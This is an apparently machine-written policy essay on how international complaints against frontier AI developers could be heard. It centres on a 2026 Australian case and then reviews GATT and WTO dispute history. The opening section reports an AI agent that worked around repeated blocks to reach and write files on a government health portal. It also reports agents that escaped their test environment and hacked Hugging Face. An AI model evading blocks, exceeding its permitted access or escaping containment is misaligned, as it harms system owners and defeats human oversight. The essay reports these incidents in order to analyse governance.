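# Dispute resolution mechanisms for international complaints about frontier AI developers

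## Complaints about frontier AI developers and where they can go today

Frontier AI developers are companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Most have their headquarters in the United States or China, but their systems can reach computers and people in any country. If a system causes harm or alarm abroad, those affected can complain to the company, a government or a national court. No international body exists to hear such complaints. Anyone designing one would have to decide who could bring a case, whether the losing side could block a finding from taking effect, and whether it would have to obey the finding. An Australian case from 2026 illustrates how complaints are handled without such a body.

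### The Medicare portal and Hugging Face

On 18 June 2026, researchers at OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, gave an internal model a question about public spending on medicines. The model ran as an agent, meaning it could browse and act online over many steps without a person directing each one. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave the first public account in *Press conference* (Prime Minister of Australia, 2026). He said the agent was repeatedly blocked, worked around the blocks, and reached non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It also wrote files to the server. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, OpenAI later explained that the agent had found a way to make the server run instructions sent through the public reporting page, with no account or password. The portal held aggregate statistics,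 and neither OpenAI nor the government has reported any sign that the agent saw personal records.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. The company did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, twelve weeks after the access. It did so by emailing a public mailbox for security tip-offs at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. Staff there read the email about 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September, graded the impact "low" and took the portal offline. Albanese's office learned of the incident on 19 September, and he announced it publicly on 24 September, Australian time.

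Australia learned of the break-in from OpenAI, whose agent had carried it out. WSVN's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* reports that, according to Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible, officials were not confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave them a technical briefing on 22 September. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, accepted at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October that without the email the breach "might not have been discovered". Australia, as the complainant, therefore depended on the respondent, OpenAI, for most of its evidence. This put Australia in a weak position, and a new tribunal would not fix the problem unless it could also demand records.

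Kwon apologised at the hearing and said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches. Sam Altman, the chief executive, declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. By then OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of security incidents involving its agents, so there are many possible complainants besides Australia.

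The Australian government published the recommendations of its own rapid review on 10 November and accepted all 18, but did not publish the full report. One recommendation, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is only to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The published review creates no new duty and sets no start date, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out. Ministers went further in their announcements, promising an AI safety regulator with power to impose significant penalties. Officials will also look at a "failure to prevent" offence for developers that take no reasonable steps to stop a model from doing harm, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which also reports the promised regulator.

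In July 2026, weeks after the Medicare access, a swarm of OpenAI agents escaped their testing environment, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, an American company that hosts open-source AI models. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes how the UN's scientific panel on AI set out these events for governments in September. OpenAI found the Australian breach while reviewing its records after the Hugging Face attack.

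### Who can complain now, and to whom

A complaint might come from a state, a user, a commercial rival or a company whose systems an AI agent has entered. It might concern the developer or its home state, the country where the developer is based and whose law governs it most directly.

Australia tried most of what a state can try against a developer. Albanese rebuked Altman by telephone, set up a taskforce, sent the matter to a parliamentary committee and asked for advice on a police referral. In September he said there would "obviously be legal consequences", but by November there were none. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the Australian Federal Police told the parliamentary inquiry they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. This reason is odd because the victim was the government,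 which could presumably have made the report.

It is still unclear whether OpenAI broke Australian law. Head Topics describes the access as lawful under current rules, but no court has ruled on it, and Marles, the deputy prime minister, had said in September that the incident "definitely does raise questions" about its legality. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* notes that Australian law prohibits computer intrusion. A prosecutor would probably struggle to prove intent, because the offence was written for human hackers and nobody had asked the company's software to do what it did. A regulator might avoid that problem, but Australia had none for AI models. Rebecca Johnson, a specialist in AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, said in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push* (2026) that there was "no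 federal oversight" of them.

Australia's only tool against OpenAI's home state, the United States, was diplomacy. MyJoyOnline's *OpenAI agent 'infiltrated' Australian government website, PM says* reported that Albanese met President Donald Trump in New York shortly before disclosing the breach, and that Albanese declined to say whether he had raised it. Two plausible reasons for his reticence are that Washington had already criticised Australia's social media rules, and that a government that wants American AI investment has to decide how hard to press a complaint about a leak of harmless statistics. A general weakness of diplomacy is that the strength of a complaint matters less than what else the two governments want from each other at the time.

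A company in Hugging Face's position can sue. Hugging Face and OpenAI are both American, so American courts can hear Hugging Face's claim and bind OpenAI. A victim in Kenya or Norway would have to either sue in an American court or win at home and then try to collect from a company whose assets are mostly elsewhere. Victims also need evidence to win. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told the UN Security Council on 23 September that developers should have to share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

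Users have smaller losses and less money for lawyers, so in practice they go to a consumer or privacy regulator, if their country has a suitable one. Sometimes their complaint is against the developer's home government. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, another American developer, to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models over a reported safeguard bypass. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* recounts the episode and the doubts it raised about how anyone could have the order reviewed. A hospital in Brazil that had built software on those models would have had no obvious place to take a complaint against the US government.

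A company might complain that a competitor skipped safety work to release a model sooner. Competition authorities and courts could in principle hear this complaint, but the company would have to prove its own loss, and the loss from having been more careful than a competitor is hard to quantify. The European Union offers complainants of every kind more options than most places do, and some complaints there can end in binding decisions.

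### Why no international body has jurisdiction

A national court can summon a company without its consent, but an international tribunal can hear a case against a state only if that state has agreed. The state may agree to a single case after a dispute has arisen, or it may agree in advance through a treaty or a general declaration. Consent given in advance creates compulsory jurisdiction, which means the tribunal can hear a case without the respondent's further agreement.

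The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court for disputes between states, is the obvious forum for a case such as Australia's. But in 1985 the United States gave notice that it was withdrawing its general acceptance of the Court's compulsory jurisdiction. Australia would therefore need either new American consent or a treaty that gives the Court jurisdiction over the dispute, and no AI treaty in force does so.

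Standing is the right to bring a complaint before a given body. Under Article 34 of the Court's Statute, only states can be parties to contentious cases, so Hugging Face cannot bring one and OpenAI cannot be a respondent. A private victim's claim can reach the Court only through espousal, where a state takes up the claim of its own citizen or company against another state. The state decides whether to bring the claim, and the victim must normally have tried the respondent's own courts first. Australia would not need espousal for the Medicare portal, because its own agency was injured. Espousal cannot help Hugging Face, because its government is also OpenAI's, and a state cannot bring an international claim against itself.

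Even with jurisdiction and standing settled, Australia would have to identify a wrong by the United States itself. A state is not responsible for a private company's conduct merely because the company is headquartered there. The usual basis for a claim is due diligence, a state's duty to make reasonable efforts to stop companies under its control from causing harm abroad. Australia would have to show that the United States had not made reasonable efforts, at a time when there was little agreement on which efforts to contain an AI agent were reasonable.

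The UN General Assembly can vote, without American consent, to ask the Court for an advisory opinion on a legal question. It did this for climate change, and in July 2025 the Court issued an opinion on what states owe one another. The Assembly could conceivably make a similar request about the duties of AI developers' home states, but the opinion would state the law in general and would not settle the Medicare portal dispute.

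### Legal force and the power to block

A finding is binding if the respondent has a legal obligation to carry it out. It is blockable if one or more parties can prevent it from taking effect. These properties are separate, so a finding can be binding but still blockable, or have no legal force and still be impossible for the losing party to block.

If a treaty let Australia take the Medicare incident to a panel, a small group of experts appointed to decide one dispute, the panel might find that the United States had failed to supervise OpenAI properly. The treaty could make panel reports binding once the member states adopt them, so the report's legal force would depend on the rule for adoption. Under positive consensus, the members adopt a report only if no member objects, so the United States could block it alone. Under reverse consensus, the members adopt the report unless all of them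 agree to reject it. Rejection would then require Australia to vote against a finding in its own favor, which it has no reason to do. World trade law moved from positive to reverse consensus in 1995, though findings were meant to be binding under both rules.

An advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice has the opposite combination. Governments may ignore it, but none of them can veto it, and any lawyer or parliament can cite it. A panel that can only make recommendations, and may publish only when both sides agree, would be weak in both respects.

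A state can also block enforcement after a ruling. In 1986 the Court ruled against the United States over its support for armed rebels in Nicaragua and the mining of Nicaraguan harbours. The judgment was binding and no party could block it. Nicaragua then asked the Security Council to call for compliance, and the United States vetoed the resolution. So any proposed system could allow a veto in at least three places: before the case starts, when the members adopt the finding, and when the winner seeks enforcement.

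### What governments, developers and scientists asked for in 2026

Calls for an international AI body increased during 2026. None of the proposals, as press reports describe them, included a body to hear complaints or decide disputes.

In June Anthropic wrote that slowing global AI development "would likely be a good thing" if it were possible, and about a week later OpenAI called for an international organisation, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reported. OpenAI wanted the organisation to make coordinated action possible, "including slowing frontier development when needed". Such a body would manage the pace of the whole industry, so it would not directly help a government with a complaint against one company.

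On 21 September President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which 22 leaders endorsed. They asked developers for mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, and governments for common standards and shared reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI systems cross defined capability thresholds. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) lists Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as a signatory, but not the leaders of the United States, China, Britain or France. Albanese's office had known about the Medicare portal for two days, yet the text he endorsed appears to offer no remedy to a state in Australia's position.

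Two days later the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist, asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared reporting mechanism. Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, both asked for common standards and some form of incident notification. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". That objection would apply to a complaints body with any power over American companies.

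On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and President Xi Jinping, the United States announced a narrower arrangement with China, consisting of a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026). The next exchange is due by November. This is the only arrangement of the year that both AI powers joined. Australia would have no seat in it because it links only the two governments. The announced terms do not provide for either side to judge the other's companies or to submit to a third party's view.

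On 26 September, Singapore proposed a UN framework convention on AI safeguards, using existing UN bodies as models for standards and verification. Whether an international body under such a convention would have its own enforcement powers remains open. On 13 October, around 400 scientists from 34 countries published an open letter on AI systems with advanced hacking abilities. They called for an international body to oversee containment standards and keep a registry of significant security incidents, which would eventually be public, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). Of all these proposals, the registry would probably help a complainant most. If prompt filing had been required, Australia would have known in August. But the registry would not establish who was at fault or what they owed.

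Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported on 24 November that UN Secretary-General António Guterres had given countries a year to develop a global framework for managing AI risks. The difficulty of agreeing on one was clear the next day, when the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and development questions, approved a Russian-sponsored draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The mild draft would confirm the UN as a host for talks between governments on how civilian AI can serve development, and it addresses support for the UN's scientific panel and global dialogue on AI. The United States and the European Union still objected, and Norway voted against it two months after its prime minister helped launch the call for a new UN institution, as EconoTimes' *UN committee approves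 AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reported. Many of the objections concerned procedure and the draft's overlap with other UN talks, so the vote is weak evidence of what these governments would accept in a treaty. The General Assembly has scheduled an informal plenary on responsible AI for 15 December, ahead of the next global dialogue in May 2027.

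## GATT panels, 1948–1994: rulings the losing government could block

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a treaty limiting tariffs and other barriers to trade in goods, took effect in January 1948 and was succeeded by the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 1995. Under GATT, a government that lost a dispute could block the ruling. Governments brought hundreds of complaints, and most of those that lost still changed at least part of the disputed practice, though compliance got noticeably worse in the 1980s.

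Only member governments could bring complaints, and only against each other. A company shut out of a foreign market had to rely on its own government to take up its case, a loose form of espousal.

### From consultation to adoption

A complaint began with talks. Article XXII required each government to consider another's representations sympathetically and to consult. Under Article XXIII, a government could complain that it was losing a benefit the treaty had promised, usually because another member had broken a rule. It could also complain about a lawful measure that unexpectedly upset the original bargain. If talks failed, the complainant could refer the matter to the full membership, which had to investigate and then make a recommendation or ruling. In serious cases, the members could authorise the complainant to retaliate by withdrawing trade benefits from the respondent.

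The treaty did not specify who would investigate complaints. According to the WTO's *GATT disputes*, members at first used working parties of five to seven governments, including both sides of the dispute, so the respondent helped judge its own case. In 1952 they created a Panel on Complaints with representatives of seven governments, which heard both sides and showed them a draft of its report before issuing it. Over the following decades, panels of three or five experts almost completely replaced working parties. Most panellists were government officials, often from smaller trading countries such as Switzerland and New Zealand, and none came from the disputing governments.

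A panel's report had no legal force until the members adopted it, usually through the GATT Council. The treaty allowed majority votes, but by custom members acted only by positive consensus, so the respondent could veto adoption. It could also stop a case at several earlier stages. In April 1989 the members agreed on reforms that removed some of these earlier chances to block.

| Stage | What the respondent could do before 1989 | What changed in 1989 |
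|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Drag out the talks | The complainant could request a panel after 60 days |
| Creating a panel | Object in the Council | The Council had to create the panel by the second meeting at which the request was on its agenda, unless it decided otherwise |
| Choosing members and terms of reference | Refuse to agree | After 20 days, GATT's Director-General could choose the members, and standard terms applied |
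| Adopting the report | Object in the Council | Nothing |
| Authorising retaliation | Object in the Council | Nothing |

Members authorised retaliation only once, in 1952, when they allowed the Netherlands to limit imports of American wheat flour because the United States was restricting dairy imports.

### How often governments used the veto

The WTO counts 316 disputes under GATT and its side agreements. These led to 136 reports, of which members adopted 96. Respondents blocked 28 of the other 40. Nine more never came up for adoption, in some cases because the parties had already settled. In two cases the Council "took note" of the report without adopting it, and in one the parties disagreed about whether the report had been adopted.

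Blocking was fairly rare for most of the period. In the late 1950s members adopted only two of 11 reports, but this probably had little to do with vetoes. Several governments had complained about the newly founded European Economic Community, and the members moved those complaints into tariff negotiations. The adoption rate in the 1980s was higher than the decade's reputation suggests. At most 15 of the decade's 50 reports went unadopted, an upper limit calculated by taking the overall number of unadopted reports and subtracting those from periods with published totals.

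Members adopted the smallest share of reports after the 1989 reforms, only 11 of 27 between 1990 and 1995. One likely reason is that respondents could no longer prevent a panel from sitting, so cases they would once have stopped early now reached the final veto. Governments were also bringing more complaints under separate codes on subsidies and dumping (selling exports at unfairly low prices), and adoption rates under those codes were low. The figures do not show how much each factor contributed. Still, if a designer removes the early vetoes and keeps the last one, respondents will probably use it more.

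### An accepted ruling and a blocked one

Section 337 of the US Tariff Act of 1930 lets a trade agency bar imports that infringe American patents. In 1987 the European Community complained that the procedure treated foreign goods worse than American ones. An importer accused of infringement faced tight deadlines and might also have to defend the same product in court, while an American manufacturer facing the same accusation only had to defend itself in court. In January 1989 a panel found that many parts of the procedure broke GATT rules.

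The United States could have blocked the report indefinitely, but after holding out for some months it let the Council adopt it. It promised to change the procedure only if the Uruguay Round, the trade negotiations then under way, produced a satisfactory agreement on intellectual property. Congress amended the law at the end of 1994, after the Round had produced one. *A Statistical Profile of GATT Dispute Settlement Cases* (Hudec, Kennedy and Sgarbossa, 1993), published before the amendment, classed the case as a legal failure.

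In 1982 the United States complained under the GATT subsidies code about the European Community's subsidies for pasta exports. The code tolerated some export subsidies on farm products but banned them on processed goods, and the Community argued that it was subsidising the wheat in the pasta. In 1983 most of the panel disagreed, and the Community blocked adoption of the panel's report. In 1985 the United States raised duties on European pasta, formally because of a separate dispute about citrus fruit, and the Community raised duties on American lemons and walnuts. They settled the pasta dispute in 1987, when the Community agreed to cut the subsidy on pasta sold to the United States.

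Hudec and colleagues count the pasta case as a success, although members never adopted the ruling. It is hard to separate the panel's influence from that of the American duties. But the two cases show that adoption is a poor measure of whether a system works, because a government can accept a finding and do nothing for years, or make concessions after rejecting one.

Blocking could also get a government a better legal result. In 1976 panels ruled against an American tax break for exporters, known as DISC, and against tax rules in France, Belgium and the Netherlands. All four governments blocked adoption for years. In 1981 the Council adopted the reports with an understanding that in effect reversed the findings against the three European countries. The United States later replaced most of the DISC law but left much of the problem unresolved.

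### What Hudec's study measured

Robert Hudec, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, and two co-authors compiled the 207 GATT complaints they could find from 1948 to 1989. For each one, they recorded the parties, the measure in dispute, how far the case went and what eventually happened to the measure.

They first identified the complaints with legal merit, since no system should be blamed for failing to enforce a bad claim. They counted a complaint as valid if a panel or the members upheld it (68 cases) or if the respondent settled or conceded (64). They added nine dropped complaints where they judged that the claim was good and the complainant had lost faith in the procedure. Excluding two cases whose results they could not trace left 139 valid complaints.

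A case then counted as a full success if the respondent removed all or nearly all of the measure, and as a partial success if it took significant steps short of that. It counted as a failure if the respondent did nothing, or if the measure was a pressure tactic and ended only when the complainant gave in. The coding did not consider whether a panel report was adopted.

| Period | Complaints filed | Valid, result known | Full success | Partial success | Failure |
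|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1948–59 | 53 | 38 | 28 | 9 | 1 |
| 1960s | 7 | 7 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 1970s | 32 | 19 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| 1980s | 115 | 75 | 43 | 18 | 14 |
| Total | 207 | 139 | 83 | 40 | 16 |

The overall success rate is 88%, which is high for a system without compulsion, but the coding inflates it somewhat. The study treated a settled complaint as valid because the respondent had given way, so no settlement could count as a failure. It also left out 18 complaints that governments had abandoned after meeting resistance, because the records were too thin to judge the merits. If all 18 were valid, the success rate would drop to 78%.

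The figure least open to these objections covers only complaints that a panel or the members upheld. Of the 67 such complaints with known results, 60 (90%) led to at least partial correction. In 37 of those 60, the respondent fully removed the measure in direct response to the ruling.

Even this figure would be a poor guide to how a similar body would handle the Medicare portal breach. GATT was good at getting governments to remove measures still in force, but it struggled with short-lived ones, such as limits on fruit imports after a heavy harvest, which might expire before a panel could act. An AI agent's break-in is usually over before anyone complains. A complaint that a home state supervises its developers badly would be closer to the cases GATT handled well, because poor supervision continues after the incident and a government can correct it.

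### Why governments complied without compulsion

One explanation is that the main users expected to face each other in later disputes. The United States, the European Community or a Community member took part in 190 of the 207 complaints. The United States was a complainant 73 times and a respondent 52 times. A government that ignored a ruling might later want another government to obey one, and a reputation for defiance would make that harder. Australia and the United States would not have this relationship over AI incidents, because Australia has no frontier AI developer and the United States would have little reason to fear a similar complaint in return.

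A ruling could also help the government that lost. Removing a trade barrier angers the industry it protects, and Hudec and colleagues suggest that ministers sometimes preferred to contest a complaint and lose, because they could then blame GATT for the change.

Much of the system's effect may have come before any ruling. Some 180 of the WTO's 316 disputes ended without a report. Reinhardt (2001), in *Adjudication without Enforcement in GATT Disputes*, found that respondents conceded more before judgment than after it, even though they could ignore the judgment. He attributes this to the complainant's uncertainty about how the respondent would react to losing. If the complainant sees an even chance that a loss would force the respondent to drop the measure entirely, it should refuse any offer worth less than half of full removal, ignoring legal costs. A respondent who wants to avoid a ruling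 therefore has to offer at least that much. Once the respondent has defied a ruling, the complainant no longer expects full removal and may settle for less. Busch and Reinhardt (2000), in *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law*, apply a similar account to more than 600 GATT and WTO disputes.

Hudec's figures do not obviously fit Reinhardt's finding. Complainants got full satisfaction in 67% of the cases they won and in 60% of those that ended in a settlement or concession. But the first group excludes complaints that lost, and the second excludes complainants who gave up and got nothing. The two studies also cover different disputes, so the comparison does not refute Reinhardt, though it suggests that the size of the effect depends heavily on how researchers code a concession.

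The least flattering explanation for GATT's success rate is that governments brought easy cases. Hudec and colleagues say that the officials who ran GATT in its early years chose only disputes they could win. Weak rules also kept hard cases out. Complaints about farm trade succeeded as often as others, but mainly because GATT law barely covered the most serious farm barriers, so few complaints about them could get started. The facts were also easier to establish than they would be in AI disputes, because the measure at issue was usually a published law or tariff. A panel rarely had to work out what had happened from records that only the respondent held.

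### What changed in the 1980s

In the three decades before 1980, every upheld complaint with a known result led to at least partial correction. In the 1980s, 33 of 40 did. The success rate for all valid complaints fell from 97% to 81%. Counting every complaint abandoned under resistance as a valid claim that failed would make the decline larger, from 94% to 67%.

Part of the decline occurred because panels took on harder disputes. Governments filed 115 complaints in the decade, more than in all the previous years combined, and began to challenge measures with strong political support at home. Panels also became more willing to give direct answers. In 1982 a panel found no violation in a case about Section 337, but in 1989 another panel ruled against the same law.

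The outcomes of complaints also fit the bargaining explanation. If a complainant no longer believes that a ruling will change the respondent's behavior, it has less reason to hold out, and the respondent has less reason to make an offer. The share of complaints that ended in a settlement or concession fell from 38% in the 1970s to 24% in the 1980s, while the share that governments withdrew or abandoned rose from 16% to 35%.

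Repeat dealing explains compliance less well. All seven failures to comply after a ruling in the 1980s involved the United States, Canada or the European Community, and four involved the United States alone. These were the heaviest users of the system, so they should have complied most reliably if repeat dealing were enough. Powerful governments apparently judged that others would keep trading with them regardless. Weaker countries were also more likely to withdraw before a ruling.

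The veto explains few of the seven failures. Hudec and colleagues mention a blocked report in only two, one involving Canadian duties on European beef and the other American duties on Swedish steel pipes. In three others, including the Section 337 case, the respondent let the Council adopt the report and then postponed compliance until the Uruguay Round ended. Removing the veto would have weakened these governments' legal position but would not have made them act.

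### Section 301

The United States increasingly acted without waiting for GATT rulings. Section 301 of its Trade Act of 1974 allowed the government to restrict imports from a country whose trade practices it judged unfair, with or without a ruling. In 1988 Congress tightened the deadlines and made action mandatory in some cases. American officials defended this partly by arguing that GATT's dispute process was too slow and too easy to block.

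Complaints about blocking had some basis. The European Community was the respondent in 19 of the 40 reports that members never adopted, and the United States was the complainant in eight, more than anyone else. But the United States was also the respondent in 13. Some of its unilateral measures concerned matters on which even an unblockable panel could not have ruled in its favour. In 1988 it raised tariffs on Brazilian goods because Brazil gave American medicines too little patent protection, although GATT did not require such protection. Brazil complained to GATT, then accepted the American demands, and the United States lifted the tariffs.

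Countries under trade pressure had little protection. Japan complained in 1987 about American tariffs imposed over semiconductors, and withdrew the complaint after partly meeting the American demands. The European Community complained in 1989 about an American decision under the Trade Act on its oilseed subsidies, and the WTO's *Participation in GATT Disputes (1948-1995)* lists no panel for that complaint. The Community used similar tactics itself. France, for instance, sent all Japanese video recorders through a tiny customs post in Poitiers until Japan agreed to limit its exports. But the United States was the target of five of the eight abandoned complaints about such pressure that Hudec and colleagues classed as failures.

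By December 1991 the Uruguay Round negotiators had a draft that addressed the American complaints with new rules on services and intellectual property and a dispute procedure almost as fast as Section 301. The procedure included the reverse consensus rule that took effect in 1995. Hudec and colleagues, writing during the talks, thought the package could bring the United States back into compliance if its real grievance was that rulings were slow and could be blocked. They expected the new procedure to face the same problems if that grievance was a pretext for refusing international legal discipline.

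## The World Trade Organization: rulings that stand unless every member objects

The WTO opened in January 1995 with a dispute procedure that took away the losing government's veto over rulings. Member governments had agreed to the procedure in the *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes*, usually called the Dispute Settlement Understanding. For almost 25 years, a losing government could delay a ruling but not block it. Since December 2019, many governments have again been able to block rulings by appealing to a body that has too few members to hear appeals.

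### From complaint to retaliation

As under GATT, only member governments can complain, and only about each other. The members sit as the Dispute Settlement Body, which creates panels, adopts reports and authorises retaliation. A government accepts the whole procedure when it joins the WTO, so jurisdiction is compulsory.

| Stage | Article | Time limit | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations | 4 | 60 days, or 20 in urgent cases | A settlement |
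| Creating a panel | 6 | The second meeting with the request on the agenda | Every member agreeing not to create it |
| Choosing panellists | 8 | 20 days, after which either side can ask the Director-General to choose | Nothing |
| Panel report | 12 | Normally six months, and at most nine from the panel's creation to circulation of the report | A settlement, or the complainant suspending the case |
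| Adopting the panel report | 16 | 60 days after circulation | Every member agreeing to reject it, or an appeal |
| Appeal | 17 | Normally 60 days, at most 90 | A shortage of appeal judges |
| Adopting the appeal report | 17 | 30 days after circulation | Every member agreeing to reject it |
| Compliance | 21 | At once if practicable, otherwise usually up to 15 months | The respondent's refusal |
| Authorising retaliation | 22 | 30 days after the compliance period ends, or 60 if arbitrators have to set the amount | Every member agreeing to refuse it |

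A respondent can refuse the first request for a panel but not the second. On 24 November 2026, the United States refused Brazil's first request for a panel on additional American duties of 25% and 12.5%, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). Both duties follow investigations under Section 301, the law the United States used in the 1980s to punish foreign trade practices without a GATT ruling. Article 23 of the Understanding forbids members to decide for themselves that another member has broken WTO rules, or to retaliate without authorisation. Brazil says the duties break both the Understanding and GATT, while the United States says the investigations address long-standing concerns about Brazilian policies that harm it.

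Panels decide facts as well as law, and Article 13 lets them ask any person or organisation for information. This would help in a case like Australia's, where the developer held most of the evidence. The Appellate Body, the WTO's appeal court, ruled in 1999 that governments have a duty to answer such requests, and that a panel may draw unfavourable conclusions if they refuse. But a panel cannot penalise a company that withholds its records, and the company's home state may not have copies.

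Either side can appeal on points of law. Three of the Appellate Body's seven members hear the appeal, and the Dispute Settlement Body then adopts their report by reverse consensus. Members have never rejected a report under this rule.

An adopted report obliges the respondent to bring its measure into line with the rules, but the respondent normally owes nothing for harm already done. If the respondent misses the deadline for compliance, the two sides negotiate compensation, which is voluntary. If they have not agreed within 20 days, the complainant can ask to retaliate by withdrawing trade benefits. The value of the benefits withdrawn must match the harm, and the complainant should first look for them in the same sector. If the respondent disputes the amount, arbitrators decide, and neither side can appeal.

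Members are supposed to authorise retaliation within 30 days of the end of the compliance period, but a panel checking whether the respondent has complied can take 90 days, so the deadlines conflict. Governments often avoid this conflict by signing an agreement on which step comes first. Indonesia and the European Union notified one in June 2026 in a dispute over palm oil, according to the EU diplomatic service's *EU Statements at the Regular Dispute Settlement Meeting, 23 June 2026* (EEAS, 2026).

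The dispute over an American tax break for exporters shows what the new procedure could do. The United States had blocked a GATT ruling against the first version, DISC, for years, and Congress replaced DISC with a similar scheme in 1984. The EU challenged that scheme at the WTO and won in 2000, then won again in 2002 against the law that replaced it. Arbitrators allowed the EU to retaliate against about $4 billion of trade a year. The EU imposed low tariffs in March 2004 and raised them every month, and Congress voted to repeal the tax break that October. The repeal came more than four years after the first WTO ruling, but the United States could not block any of the steps.

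Smaller complainants have much less leverage. Antigua and Barbuda won a case in 2005 against American restrictions on foreign online gambling. Arbitrators valued its losses at $21 million a year, and in 2013 the members authorised it to suspend protection of American intellectual property. Antigua did not use the permission in the years that followed, and the United States kept its restrictions. *Into the Void* (Naidu, 2026), a paper for the South Centre, a research body run by developing countries, argues that most members cannot do enough economic damage to make a large one comply. An AI complaint from a country that buys little from the developer's home state would face the same problem.

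### Caseload, compliance and delay

Governments filed 615 disputes from 1995 through 2022, according to the WTO's *Annual Report 2023* (2023), or about 22 a year. They filed only 10 in 2024 and 13 in 2025, according to MLex's *WTO complaints rose in 2025 as members pursue reform, annual report says* (2026). The largest economies are still the heaviest users. The United States has filed 124 complaints and the EU 114, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026).

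Trade lawyers commonly estimate that governments eventually comply with 80% to 90% of adopted rulings against them. This is close to the 88% success rate that Hudec and colleagues found for GATT, so removing the veto may not have made governments much more likely to comply. The comparison is loose, because the WTO also covers services and intellectual property, and not all estimates count late or partial compliance.

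Some adopted rulings have gone unfulfilled for decades. In 2000 a panel found that an American law wrongly let many restaurants and shops play broadcast music without paying. The United States later paid $3.3 million into a fund for European musicians to cover three years, but left the law in place. It was still filing status reports in April 2026, when the EU said it wanted to resolve the case "as soon as possible", according to EEAS's *EU Statements as Delivered at the Regular DSB Meeting of 21 April* (2026).

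The Understanding allows nine months from the creation of a panel to the adoption of its report, or 12 if there is an appeal. Actual cases usually take much longer. The panel on American clean energy tax credits took 16 months just to circulate its report, which it did in January 2026. A dispute between the EU and China over patents took nearly three and a half years from the first request for talks to the final award.

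### How the United States stopped appeals

The Appellate Body reviews rulings, and Article 17 requires members to fill its vacancies as they arise. But the Dispute Settlement Body makes the appointments, and Article 2 requires it to decide by consensus unless another rule applies. Any member can therefore block an appointment, even though the negotiators removed the veto over rulings.

In 2016 the United States refused to reappoint a South Korean member of the Appellate Body, and from 2017 it blocked every appointment. An appeal needs three members to hear it, and the terms of two of the last three ended on 10 December 2019. The last member's term ended in November 2020.

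American governments of both parties have complained that the Appellate Body exceeded its powers, and some of these complaints have a clear basis in the treaty text. Appeals may "in no case" last more than 90 days, yet the Appellate Body regularly took longer and stopped asking the parties for their consent. It also let its members finish their cases after their terms had expired, under a rule it had written itself. The United States also objected that the Appellate Body reviewed panels' findings of fact and expected panels to treat its earlier rulings as binding precedents.

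The most serious objection is that the Appellate Body created obligations that governments had never accepted, although Articles 3 and 19 forbid this. The standard example is "zeroing", an American method of calculating duties on dumped imports. Officials compared export prices with prices in the exporter's home market and counted any sale above the home price as zero, instead of letting it offset sales below that price, which increased the duties. Negotiators had argued over the practice in the Uruguay Round without expressly banning it, but the Appellate Body repeatedly ruled against it. The Appellate Body's defenders reply that the treaty requires a fair comparison of prices, and that a court has to decide what that means. Both readings are defensible, so the charge of overreach is hard to settle.

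In 2019 David Walker, New Zealand's ambassador to the WTO, drafted principles that would have restated the 90-day limit and told the Appellate Body not to add obligations. The United States said that restating rules the Appellate Body had already ignored would not solve the problem. In October 2026 it listed 56 examples of overreach by the Appellate Body from 2000 to 2019. The following month it blocked, for the 102nd time, a proposal to start filling the vacancies. Colombia, speaking for the 132 members behind the proposal, replied that talks on reform do not excuse members from their duty to fill the seats. Scholars disagree about how much independence governments will tolerate in an international court, but the Appellate Body closed because one government blocked appointments to it.

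### The Inflation Reduction Act ruling

A case China brought in March 2024 shows the effect on a losing respondent. The Inflation Reduction Act, a 2022 American law, gave clean energy projects a bonus tax credit if all their structural steel and iron was American, along with a share of their manufactured components that would rise from 40% to 55% for most projects. China argued that the bonus was a prohibited subsidy and discriminated against imports.

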